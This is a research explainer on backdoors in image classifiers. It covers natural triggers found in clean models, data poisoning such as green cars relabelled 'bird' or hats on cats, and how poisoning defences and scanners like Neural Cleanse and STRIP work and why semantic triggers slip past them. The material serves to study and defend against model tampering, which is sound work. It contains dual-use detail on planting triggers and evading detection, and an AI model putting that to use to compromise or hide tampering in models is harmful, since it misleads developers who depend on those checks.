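The triggers in the table are also less realistic than their names suggest. In the reflection test, the search optimised the pattern it blended into the image, so the result didn't need to look like a reflection of anything. An ASR of 79.7% therefore doesn't mean that real reflections would make a model assign four-fifths of images to one class.

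The researchers also tried a kind of trigger that they had not planted in any model. They altered the strength of fine and coarse patterns in each image, with a tight limit on the total change. The search found triggers with an average ASR of 89.4% on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. These triggers looked like raindrops or ripples on water in the altered images.

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. Their attacker needs a copy of the model and some sample images, but doesn't have to tamper with any training data. The attacker has to accept whatever pattern the search finds, so someone who wants a particular pair of sunglasses to work as the trigger would usually still have to plant the backdoor.

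### Does the dataset cause natural backdoors?

If natural backdoors come from the training data, a trigger found in one model should work in others trained on the same data. To test this, Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on five others. All eight models had different designs. Some triggers were meant to make a model classify every image as a cat (class 3), and others to do this only to images of dogs (class 5).

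Most of the triggers had an attack success rate above 70% on models not used in the search. The weakest, a style change meant to work on every class, still changed about half of the predictions in three networks. The researchers suspect that all the models learn similar misleading details from the dataset.

In a second test, they trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the training images, and searched each model for a patch trigger. All three triggers consisted mainly of blue pixels.

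| Trigger found in | ASR on model 0 | ASR on model 1 | ASR on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model 1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Model 2 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

Each model trained on a random 80% of the images, so any two still shared about four-fifths of their training data. The test shows that natural triggers survive a moderate change of data, but not what happens with entirely different photographs. The choice of cats and dogs may also have helped in the first test, because networks often confuse the two anyway.

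A network's design has some influence too. Triggers found in a ResNet-50, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas of the image, rarely worked on a vision transformer, which can compare distant areas from the start. However, a dog-to-cat trigger found in the transformer had an ASR of 80.4% there and 72.4% on ResNet-50. Training settings mattered less. When the researchers retrained one network with smaller batches of images, the ASR of the existing triggers fell by around 20% but stayed at about 50% or more.

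All of this is consistent with the dataset being the main cause, but the models also have similar designs and training methods. A stronger test would be to train the same network on a separate collection of photographs of the same ten classes and see whether the triggers stop working.

### Finding triggers without attacking a model

In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) look for triggers in the dataset itself. Earlier methods usually found a harmful change to an image by testing or optimising it against a trained network. Mandal and colleagues ask whether the statistics of the training images are enough to find one.

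Mandal and colleagues first searched ImageNet for patterns strongly correlated with particular labels. Any such search will find some correlations by chance. For example, testing 100 unrelated patterns against each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false correlations. The researchers therefore used statistical controls to remove these, then showed that the remaining signals change models' predictions in a predictable direction.

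The signals were more targeted than generic corruptions such as blur or noise, which lower accuracy without steering the model towards one chosen class. They also worked across different network designs. This is more direct evidence for the dataset's role than the transfer tests, because the patterns were chosen without reference to any model's weaknesses.

However, these signals may have a weaker effect than a planted backdoor. According to an unsigned summary on the document-sharing site DocShare, they moved the target class up a model's ranking, or into its top few answers, but did not consistently make it the first answer. ASR counts only first answers, so a signal that raised "deer" from tenth place to second would score zero.

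If the dataset is the cause, better data might be a remedy. Tao and colleagues suggest making the training set more diverse, for instance by adding a much larger collection of unlabelled images. But progress may be slow. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and found that robustness grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each tenfold increase therefore brings roughly the same gain, and the whole range covers only a little more than four such increases. This evidence is indirect, because their tests used masks, manipulated objects and changes of style rather than optimised triggers.

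### Natural trojans and false alarms

Natural backdoors are a practical problem for anyone who scans models for planted ones. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop such scans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), defines trojans as malicious backdoors deliberately hidden in a model. It also describes "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a wrong shortcut from its training data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker might be able to exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger.

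"Natural trojan" is an awkward term under that definition, because nobody hid anything. The report's technical chapter also uses the term "natural vulnerabilities", and probes them with patch attacks. "Natural vulnerability" fits better because it describes a weakness without implying that anyone intended it.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful detection method in the programme's competitions. It searches for a small image change that makes a model assign many images to one class, and treats such a change as a sign of tampering. But Tao and colleagues used essentially the same kind of search to find triggers in clean models. They also ran three existing scanners on their downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS 53 and Pixel 65, all of them patches. Any of these could lead a developer to reject a model that nobody had poisoned.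 Tao and colleagues add that an earlier study, EX-RAY, traced many false positives to natural backdoors.

Such a result is a false alarm if the developer wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, which may be impossible to determine from the images and labels alone. It may be correct if the developer wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the model. Reese and colleagues likewise think some of the programme's methods could be useful for finding and fixing ordinary safety flaws.

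### Are these just adversarial examples?

An obvious objection is that the searches by Tao and colleagues rediscover adversarial examples, and that "backdoor" is only a more alarming name for them.

| | Adversarial example for one image | Universal adversarial perturbation | Natural backdoor in Tao and colleagues' searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works on** | The image it was made for | Most images | Most images from one class or from all classes |
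| **Size** | Usually too small to notice | Usually too small to notice | Can be obvious, if a person would still give the same label |
| **Works on other networks** | Often, but less often with a chosen target class | Often | Often, though patterns of random-looking pixels may not |
| **Can a person name it?** | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

A natural backdoor trigger works across many images, which separates it from an adversarial example made for a single image but not from a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on most images. Having a target class doesn't firmly separate natural backdoors from universal perturbations either. Tao and colleagues say that a universal perturbation has no particular target class, but Benz and colleagues, whom they cite, had already published a targeted kind in 2020.

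Size better distinguishes universal perturbations from patches. A universal perturbation usually changes every pixel slightly, while a patch changes a few pixels a lot, so a defence against one may not stop the other. Tao and colleagues tested a method that can guarantee correct answers despite universal perturbations. It did so for 41% of CIFAR-10 images, but for none of the images with a natural patch trigger.

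Adversarial training, in which a network learns from correctly labeled images that were altered to fool it, gave a similar result. Five ImageNet networks were trained this way to resist changes of different sizes. Patch triggers kept an ASR above 70% on the networks with weaker protection. On the most strongly protected network, the search found a working patch only by exceeding the size limit, but that network's clean accuracy was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training.

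Tao and colleagues had more success retraining a CIFAR-10 model on one kind of natural trigger. Training on patch triggers lowered the ASR of patches from 95.0% to 26.9% and clean accuracy by only two points. The sunrise-style trigger still worked on 73.3% of images, down from 89.9%, and the composite trigger still worked on all of them. These triggers therefore exploit at least partly different weaknesses, even within one model.

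None of this shows that natural backdoors have a different underlying cause from adversarial perturbations. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that networks are most vulnerable to changes along the same directions they use to tell classes apart. They argue that this also explains why universal perturbations exist. A natural trigger could work for the same reason, by adding a feature the network already treats as evidence for the target class.

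The evidence on transfer supports this view. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) noted that adversarial examples with a chosen target class tend to work less well on other network designs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 designs and found that adversarial examples transfer much better when made on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Adversarially trained networks rely more on features that survive small changes to the image. Tao and colleagues' dog-to-cat triggers fit this pattern. The trigger from the vision transformer showed cat features and also worked on ResNet-50, while those from ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely transferred.

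A trigger that transfers well may therefore be partly recognisable to a person. But if a trigger adds enough cat features to an image of a dog, a person's answer will change too, and the trigger no longer counts as a backdoor.

The objection that these triggers are just adversarial examples is largely right for the patches of random-looking pixels. They are universal, targeted adversarial examples with a looser limit on size, and "backdoor" mainly describes how an attacker could use them. The objection is much weaker for antlers or a grassy background, because these features appear in ordinary photographs without any optimisation. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) collected real photographs that contain a misleading feature of an ImageNet class but not the object itself, and used them to measure how much models depend on such features. The features were found using an adversarially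 trained model, but they also affected models without adversarial training.

*Statistical Adversaries* falls between these two cases. Its signals come from real images and aren't optimised against a model, but they don't have to be visible. *Useful Nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models trained only on patterns people can't interpret scored well above chance on five medical image tasks. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, 2025) analysed 47 networks that convert images into numerical descriptions, and found that JPEG quality influenced which images the networks treated as similar. If most pictures of one class came from the same website, their compression could become a natural trigger that people wouldn't notice.

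## Can a planted backdoor be told apart from a spurious correlation?

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not define the class. For example, a model may answer "cow" because an image has a grassy background, although a cow can also stand on a beach. The link between green cars and the label "bird" in a poisoned dataset also fits this definition.

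### Birds on water and patches on skin

The standard example of a spurious correlation is Waterbirds, a dataset of 4,795 training pictures for sorting birds into water birds and land birds. Most of the water birds have water behind them, and most of the land birds have land. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures, a model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time, in training and on test pictures with the same mix. It would be right only half the time on test pictures where each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water.

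Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, use this example to explain what makes a feature spurious. The background is spurious because its relationship to the label changes from one collection of pictures to another, while the bird's stays the same. Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on the background, so researchers also calculate accuracy for each combination of bird and background and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. The smallest group in Waterbirds is water birds on land.

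A medical example comes from ISIC, a public collection of skin images. Some of its pictures of benign lesions show coloured patches on the skin. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, found that a model trained to separate benign from malignant lesions had learned to use the patches. It correctly classified 87.5% of test images with patches and only 61.5% of those without. Such a model might classify a malignant lesion as benign because of a patch beside it.

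### The same mathematics

Ordinary training adjusts a model f to minimise its average error on the n training examples,

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from that label. The formula has no term for who took the picture, who labelled it or why. If an attacker and a careless photographer happened to produce identical datasets, training would treat them identically.

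Liu, Tang and colleagues formalize this connection by treating the poisoned dataset and the real world as two environments. The trigger predicts the target class in the poisoned environment but not in the real one, so it is a spurious feature by the same definition as the water behind a bird.

Their definition needs a small adjustment for semantic triggers. It assumes every training image with the trigger has the target label. If an attacker relabels 27 of 30 green cars as birds, the probability of the label "bird" given a green car is 0.9 instead of 1. The definition also assumes the trigger has no bearing on the true label, but the true label of a green car is always "car". The probability of "bird" still falls from 0.9 in the poisoned data to 0 in the real world, so the connection holds.

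A person looking at the images could distinguish dirty-label and clean-image poisoning from a correlation like the one in Waterbirds by checking the labels. The Waterbirds labels are correct, while a green car labelled "bird" is an obvious mistake. This check can't distinguish poisoning from an honest labelling error, and it doesn't help with clean-label poisoning, where every label is correct.

### Hats on cats

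Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defences borrow from robust statistics and treat poisoned examples as outliers. Statisticians can prove that such methods work when they know roughly how the clean data are distributed, for example in a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description for photographs, so there is no agreed standard for deciding that a picture is an outlier.

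Khaddaj and colleagues illustrated this by pasting computer-generated hats, which served as the trigger, onto varying numbers of ImageNet's cat pictures and leaving the labels alone. When they later added a hat to a picture from another class, the trained model's predictions shifted towards "cat". The altered pictures are at least somewhat realistic, and the researchers think more careful editing could make them look untouched. The pictures still show cats, so a detector that flagged them would be flagging plausible, correctly labelled images.

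They add that tennis balls and antlers work as triggers in models nobody poisoned. In their view, looking for a trigger is the same task as looking for hats, backgrounds or any other spurious feature.

The experiment shows that a poisoned example can look legitimate, but it doesn't show that every backdoor is equally hard to find. A person would still be suspicious of pictures from ten classes that all had a yellow square and the label "frog". Khaddaj and colleagues' claim is about what a defence can guarantee without assumptions, and a defence may still work well on attacks that fit its assumptions.

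### Four assumptions and how they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

- **Poisoned images look different inside the network.** Some defences look for outliers in the network's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples that the network represents much like clean ones.
- **The trigger has a certain form.** A defence may assume, for instance, that the trigger changes the image only slightly. A hat is a large change, but people may not find it suspicious.
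- **Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean images.** This is often true when the labels are wrong. A correctly labelled cat in a hat, however, can still help the model learn about cats.
- **The features a model needs are common.** If every useful feature appears in more training examples than the attacker can alter, a defender can ignore rare features and guarantee that no attack of that size will succeed. But many useful features are rare, so such guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples unless the defender accepts a large loss of accuracy.

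### The strongest feature

Since a defender has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, which ties the assumption to the attack's success. They define a feature as any rule that returns 1 for some images and 0 for the rest. Its support is the set of training images for which it returns 1. For the feature "contains a green car", the support is every training image that contains a green car.

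To measure strength, imagine training many models on random parts of the dataset. Each model gives an image a score for every class. The margin is the score for the image's assigned label minus the highest score for any other label, so a positive margin means that the model gives the assigned label. For a poisoned image, that is the attacker's label. The output function g(k) is the average margin on images with the feature when the model's training data contain exactly k other images with it. The strength at k is

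s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is how much one more example with the feature changes the result.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A dataset contains eight green cars, all relabelled "bird", and eight correctly labelled frogs on brick paths.

| Images with the feature in training, k | g(k), green cars labelled "bird" | g(k), frogs on brick paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −3.2 | 2.1 |
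| 2 | −2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

With no green cars in its training data, the model gives the label "bird" a strongly negative margin on green cars. Once the training data includes four green cars labelled "bird", the average margin is positive. The margin for frogs on brick paths is positive from the start because the model can recognise them from other pictures of frogs, so adding brick-path examples changes it little. If each model trains on half the dataset, it will see about four of the eight examples of each feature, so the relevant strength is at k = 4. This is the margin gained from a fifth example, which is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 for the green cars and 2.3 − 2.2 = 0.1 for the frogs. Using strength to identify the backdoor assumes that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples.

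Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by noting that g must be low without any poisoned examples, or the model would already be compromised, and high with all of them, or the attack would fail. Somewhere in between, g must rise steeply. But this doesn't guarantee a steep rise at the point where the defender measures it, and in one of their experiments there wasn't one. With 5% of the data poisoned, half the dataset already contained so many poisoned examples that adding more barely changed g. They solved this by training each model on 30% of the data instead. They could see what had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would not know that.

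### Finding the poisoned examples

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the algorithm has to search for it:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the dataset. This took about a day on 16 data-centre graphics cards.
2. For each image, use the results to estimate how much every training example raises or lowers its margin. These estimates form a large square table, with a row and a column for each image.
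3. Look for a group of images that strongly raise one another's margins. In the table, this is a block with an unusually large sum. Finding the best block exactly would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a random group and swaps images in and out until no swap increases the sum. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 images to 5,120.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in the resulting groups, with more weight for small groups. Delete the 10% with the highest scores and retrain the model.

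Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best block contains exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is stronger than any rival by a wide enough margin and the estimates in step 2 are accurate enough. The proof doesn't cover the approximate search in step 3.

They tested the algorithm on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table compares it with ISPL, an earlier defence based on the third assumption above. In two of the clean-label attacks, the attacker also altered the images to make their true class harder to recognise, so that the network would rely more on the trigger.

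| Attacks | Poison rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, ISPL | ASR, strongest-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dirty-label | 1.5% or 5% | 50.5–99.2% | Below 1% | 0.8–2.3% |
| Two clean-label, true class obscured | 1.5% or 5% | 15.7–58.6% | Below 1% | 0.8–0.9% |
| Two clean-label, true class not obscured | 5% or 10% | 26.1–50.6% | 9.9–26.1% | 3.4–3.6% |

The new strongest-feature method was more consistent than ISPL, but ISPL did at least as well in the first six experiments. ISPL also reduced clean accuracy less, by at most about one percentage point, compared with about 1.6 to 3.3 points for the strongest-feature method.

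### Is a semantic trigger the strongest feature?

All eight attacks used small artificial patterns, such as a black pixel or a black square in the corner. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test the algorithm on the hats, so we can infer little from their results about whether it would find a semantic trigger.

A natural trigger could be weaker, for example, because its appearance varies, as with Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' jeans, or because some images with the trigger may keep their correct labels. Suppose 20 of 30 green cars are labelled "bird" and ten are labelled "car". As a simplification, assume each additional green car raises the margin by 1 on green cars with the same label and lowers it by 1 on those with the other label. A random additional green car then raises the margin by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average for a car labelled "bird" and lowers it by 1/3 for one labelled "car".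 Averaged over all 30, the strength is (2/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/9, compared with 1 if all 30 were labelled "bird".

The algorithm may still work despite this, because it can select any group of images and might pick just the 20 relabelled cars. Those 20 still raise one another's margins, but the algorithm would pick them only if they did so more strongly than any other group of that size. The dataset may contain other groups whose images strongly raise one another's margins for reasons unrelated to an attack.

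Khaddaj and colleagues' own example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed. A few pictures of the breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on it, because the model can't learn about the breed from anything else. The algorithm might therefore flag those pictures. It also deletes a fixed share of the data, even if none of it is poisoned. When 1.5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, deleting 10% removes at least 4,250 clean ones.

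Khaddaj and colleagues anticipate the objection that another feature may be stronger than the trigger. They reply that such a feature would make a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one. This is a good answer if the developer is worried about manipulation in general, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a contractor falsified labels. A weaker trigger that works 60% of the time is also still dangerous, even if antlers work 80% of the time. If a dog breed is unusually influential, the right response is probably to collect more pictures of it rather than delete the existing ones.

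### Does the difference lie in where the feature came from?

One view is that a backdoor is a spurious correlation that somebody planted. This fits the TrojAI programme's definition of a trojan as deliberately hidden. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the misleading features that models use as shortcuts, similarly describes triggers as adversarial features whose link with the target class comes from distorted sampling and is absent from the true distribution.

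Distorted sampling alone isn't enough to identify an attack. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, describe a face dataset with a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. A classifier trained on it became more likely to label any picture with a pink background "Tony Blair". That link is also absent from the true distribution, but it arose by accident.

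The procedure isn't enough to tell a planted backdoor from a spurious correlation either. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri studied rare spurious correlations by adding artificial patterns to a few correctly labelled images of one class. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues did much the same in some of their tests. An attacker carrying out simple clean-label poisoning would follow the same steps for a different purpose.

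If the distinction depends on purpose, the evidence has to come from outside the images, for example from records of who supplied each label or from a second, independent set of labels. The records could show that all the green cars labelled "bird" came from one contractor. A deliberate falsification, unlike an accidental correlation, gives the developer reason to check everything else that contractor supplied.

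### Do strength and rarity separate them?

A second approach is to look for measurable differences between the two. A typical backdoor has a rare trigger that nearly always works, and it hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum base their mathematical account on this contrast between normal behaviour on typical data and reliable errors on marked examples. The background in Waterbirds differs from such a trigger because it is common and usually helps the model give the right answer.

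But accidental correlations can be rare too. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri added patterns to between one and several thousand images in three standard datasets. They measured the share of test images that received a clearly higher probability for the target class when the pattern was present. For one pattern of random noise, this share rose significantly when only one to three images out of 50,000 or more had been altered. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, while accuracy on images with the pattern fell. A developer who saw only these results could easily mistake the correlation for a backdoor.

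A trigger's strength doesn't clearly separate planted backdoors from spurious correlations either, since Tao and colleagues found triggers in clean models that worked on about 90% of images. *Be Persistent* (2024) instead compared the internal structure of trained networks, using a mathematical method for describing shapes. Almost all the backdoors it tested on CIFAR-10 left a detectable signature. But it found similar signatures for other kinds of shortcut and attributes them all to the same root cause, so the signature doesn't show whether someone planted the feature.

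How difficult an example is to learn is another possible sign. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested this on Waterbirds with Just Train Twice, a method for improving accuracy on small groups. It trains a first model, marks the examples that model gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data with a dirty-label backdoor. The method marked these shares of each group:

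| Group | Share marked as difficult |
|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 98.5% |
| Water birds on land | 94.6% |
| Land birds on water | 36.9% |
| Birds on matching backgrounds | 5.0% |

A subpopulation attack like those of Jagielski and colleagues gave almost the same result, with 98.2% of poisoned images marked. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no method that relies only on the size of the model's error can distinguish poisoned images from a legitimate minority.

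Consider two forest images labeled "water bird" in the Waterbirds dataset, one showing a real water bird and the other a land bird with a false label. A model that relies on backgrounds predicts "land bird" for both, which counts as an error each time. Someone who knows birds could immediately see which label is false, but the model's errors alone don't show this.

### Can one repair serve both?

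A third position is that a developer doesn't need to know whether a harmful feature was planted or accidental, because the same repair works in both cases. Liu, Tang and colleagues support a version of this. They suggest that researchers could adapt methods from each field to the other, since triggers meet the definition of a spurious feature. For example, invariant learning favours features whose relationship with the label is stable across several environments. If a company had labels from two contractors and only one had relabelled green cars, invariant learning might train the classifier to ignore the colour. Similarly, backdoor defences that reconstruct triggers or look for unusual activity in a network might reveal accidental shortcuts.

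Liu, Tang and colleagues found only a few studies that had tried this, and their survey reports no experiments of its own on it. An early example, *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023), uses the connection to build a defence for language models. Another defence they describe trains one model to pick up the spurious feature, then a second to learn features independent of it.

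Yang, Akhtar and colleagues provide more direct evidence by using one method on both problems. They start with two images, one with the harmful feature and one without, and record the activity each produces inside the network. They then change the weights of one layer so that the first image produces the activity of the second. The method estimates which layer contributes most to the error, edits it, and repeats as long as overall accuracy stays within a set limit.

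The table compares this with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the cleaned images. For backdoors, the table gives the ASR. For spurious correlations, it gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between images with and without the misleading feature. A gap of zero is ideal.

| Problem | Before repair | Fine-tuning, 20 cleaned images | Editing, 1 cleaned image | Editing, 20 cleaned images |
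|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 13.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 87.2% | 21.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Spurious pattern, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Spurious pattern, ImageNet | 10.4 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Patches on skin | 26.0 | 11.5 | – | 1.5 (10 images) |

With 20 cleaned images, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell by at most about 0.2 points. On the skin images, the gap between images with and without patches closed because accuracy on those with patches fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on the others stayed at about 61%. The repair stopped the model from relying on the patches without making it better at recognising lesions.

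This method requires the developer to know what the harmful feature is and to have images with and without it. The backdoors in these tests used added trigger patterns, which are easy to leave out. For a green-car backdoor, the developer could perhaps repaint the cars with an image editor, as Herath and colleagues did to add sunglasses. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues didn't test this kind of trigger.

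When the developer doesn't know which feature is responsible, spurious correlations and backdoors can call for opposite repairs. Methods that protect small groups give difficult examples more weight, while many poisoning defences delete them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that giving these examples more weight can strengthen an attack, in one case raising its success rate from 0% to over 97%. Deleting them can harm legitimate minority groups. In one test, worst-group accuracy was 55% when the defence spared the minority examples and 41% when it deleted them along with the poisoned ones.

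They also combined the two approaches. When they set the defence to remove most of the poisoned images, it also removed so many minority examples that giving the remaining ones more weight no longer helped. When they set it to spare the minority examples, enough poisoned images remained for the extra weight to make the attack succeed.

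## Why do trigger inversion and input purification miss semantic triggers?

A developer who downloads a finished model has no training examples to delete or reweight. They can still search the model for a trigger (trigger inversion), or clean each image before the model classifies it (input purification). Both methods rely on some difference between triggered images and ordinary ones. A stamped pattern is small, looks the same in every image and doesn't belong in the picture, whereas a semantic trigger such as a green car has none of these properties.

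### The search for a small mask

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) describes a widely tested form of trigger inversion. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that sends every image to that class. This requires the finished model, some correctly labelled images and enough computing power. In a backdoored model, the smallest change for the target class can't be larger than the trigger, so a small trigger makes that class unusually easy to reach.

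Let δₜ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model assign images from all other classes to class t, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. For the target class, the method relies on

δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class i.

The left-hand part holds for any trigger that works on every image. The right-hand part is an assumption about the trigger the attacker chose.

The search takes each class in turn and looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ, which it adds to an image x by the same formula that Tao and colleagues used on clean models:

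x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ.

Every image gets the same mask, with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and the same pattern. The search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's output, ℓ measures how far that output is from class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. A solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has a |m| of 16, and so does an 8-by-8 square at a quarter of full strength. The search adjusts λ, the weight on mask size, so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t.

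The defender then compares the mask sizes of all classes. The anomaly index of a class is the absolute difference between its mask size and the median mask size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such differences. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the masks for ten classes measure 16 for "frog" and 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 74 and 80 for the others. The median is 65 and the median distance from it is 5, so the divisor is about 7.4. "Frog" has an index of 49 / 7.4, or 6.6, and the method flags it. The class with a mask of 80 also scores just over 2, but a large mask does not indicate a backdoor.

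*Neural Cleanse* tests six backdoored models, four with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger and two with triggers covering 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In the traffic-sign model, the search found a mask of size 14.7 in the same place as the real square, which had size 16. The method also wrongly flagged 23 clean classes in a face recognition model with 1,283 classes. The researchers chose the white square so that it would not occur naturally in any input, so these results are weak evidence about triggers that occur naturally.

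### Why a green car has no small mask

Suppose the ten-class model labels green cars as frogs, and its images measure 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. The search has to find one mask that makes the model label ships, dogs and red cars as frogs. If the backdoor responds to green paint on a car, the mask has to put a green car into the picture of the ship. A recognisable car might take up 20 by 12 pixels, so the mask would cover 240 pixels. In the example above, the masks for the clean classes cover only 58 to 80.

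The inequality δₜ ≤ |T| then doesn't help the defender, because |T| is 240 and a smaller change could already move images into the "frog" class without the backdoor. The search will find a smaller pattern instead, such as a patch that resembles a frog's eye. If that patch has a mask of 60, "frog" has an anomaly index of about 0.7 and looks like any other class.

Even if the defender searches only for changes that turn cars into frogs, a fixed mask works poorly because cars appear in different positions and sizes. A mask that covers the bodywork in one photograph covers the road in another. Tinting the whole image green avoids this problem, but even at a fifth of full strength, |m| is 1,024 × 0.2, or about 205. The penalty on |m| is large for any trigger that affects the whole image, including a sunset effect or a uniform colour shift. Searching each pair of classes separately also takes 90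 searches instead of ten.

A two-object trigger needs an even larger mask. In Lin and colleagues' attack, an aeroplane and a car together produce the label "bird". The same mask has to work on a picture of a frog, which contains neither object, so it must add both, which takes 480 pixels at 240 per object.

These calculations assume that the network learned the trigger the attacker intended, but it may have learned a simpler feature that scanners can find. Cheng and colleagues' sunset classifier, for example, first learned a purple tint. A network trained on a few green cars might likewise learn to respond to any green blob in the middle of the image, and a fairly small mask would then be enough to activate the backdoor.

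### When the search finds a different trigger

Natural backdoors make the comparison between classes less reliable, even for a stamped trigger. Suppose "frog" again has a mask of 16, but the other nine classes have masks of 20, 28, 35, 45, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, because some of them have small natural triggers. The median is now 52.5 and the median distance from it is 26. The index for "frog" falls from 6.6 to 0.95, although its trigger hasn't changed.

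The search can also flag the right class because of the wrong feature. If an attacker labels green cars "deer", the search may return something like antlers. The developer would correctly suspect the "deer" class, but if they trained the model to ignore antlers, it would still classify green cars as "deer".

In one of the face recognition models in *Neural Cleanse*, the attacker's trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a trigger with a mask size of 311 in a different part of the image. Switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the reconstructed trigger, cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed trigger lowered the attacker's trigger's success rate to 3.7%. Retraining on clean images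 alone lowered it to 10.9%, so the reconstructed trigger accounts for only part of the improvement.

Suppressing the real trigger may not be enough to remove the backdoor either. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) compared a network's average internal activity on triggered and clean images, then altered clean images to push the activity in the same direction as the trigger does. After several defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, the network still assigned the altered images to the target class more than 90% of the time.

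Abad and colleagues used artificial triggers in their experiments. An ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target class did about as well as their method, so the success rate alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. As evidence that it did, they argue that both methods pushed the network's activity in much the same direction as the trigger. If many patterns can activate one backdoor, a semantic backdoor might have a compact substitute that inversion could find. But their method tailors the change to each image, while Neural Cleanse needs one mask that works on all images.

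### Blending images together

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test for use after deployment. It blends each incoming image with many randomly chosen ones and records how the model classifies the blends. If an ordinary handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model classifies the blends as various digits. If the 8 has a trigger in the corner, the model classifies every blend as the attacker's chosen digit.

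STRIP measures this variety by entropy. In its simplest form, entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that name class i. If all the answers agree, H is 0. If they are evenly divided among four classes, H is 2. The defender rejects images whose entropy is below a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, fewer than 1% of triggered images got through overall in tests on three datasets.

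Gao and colleagues explicitly assume that the trigger works on any image, a strength of the attack that they treat as a weakness a defender can exploit. A green-car backdoor needs both the colour and the car, so it doesn't meet this assumption. Blending a green car with a ship makes the paint fainter and puts a second outline over the car, so the model's predictions will probably vary across blends about as much as they do for any other car. A two-object trigger works only if both objects remain recognisable in the blend. Sunglasses might be easier to detect, since they are dark, cover much of the face and work on many people.

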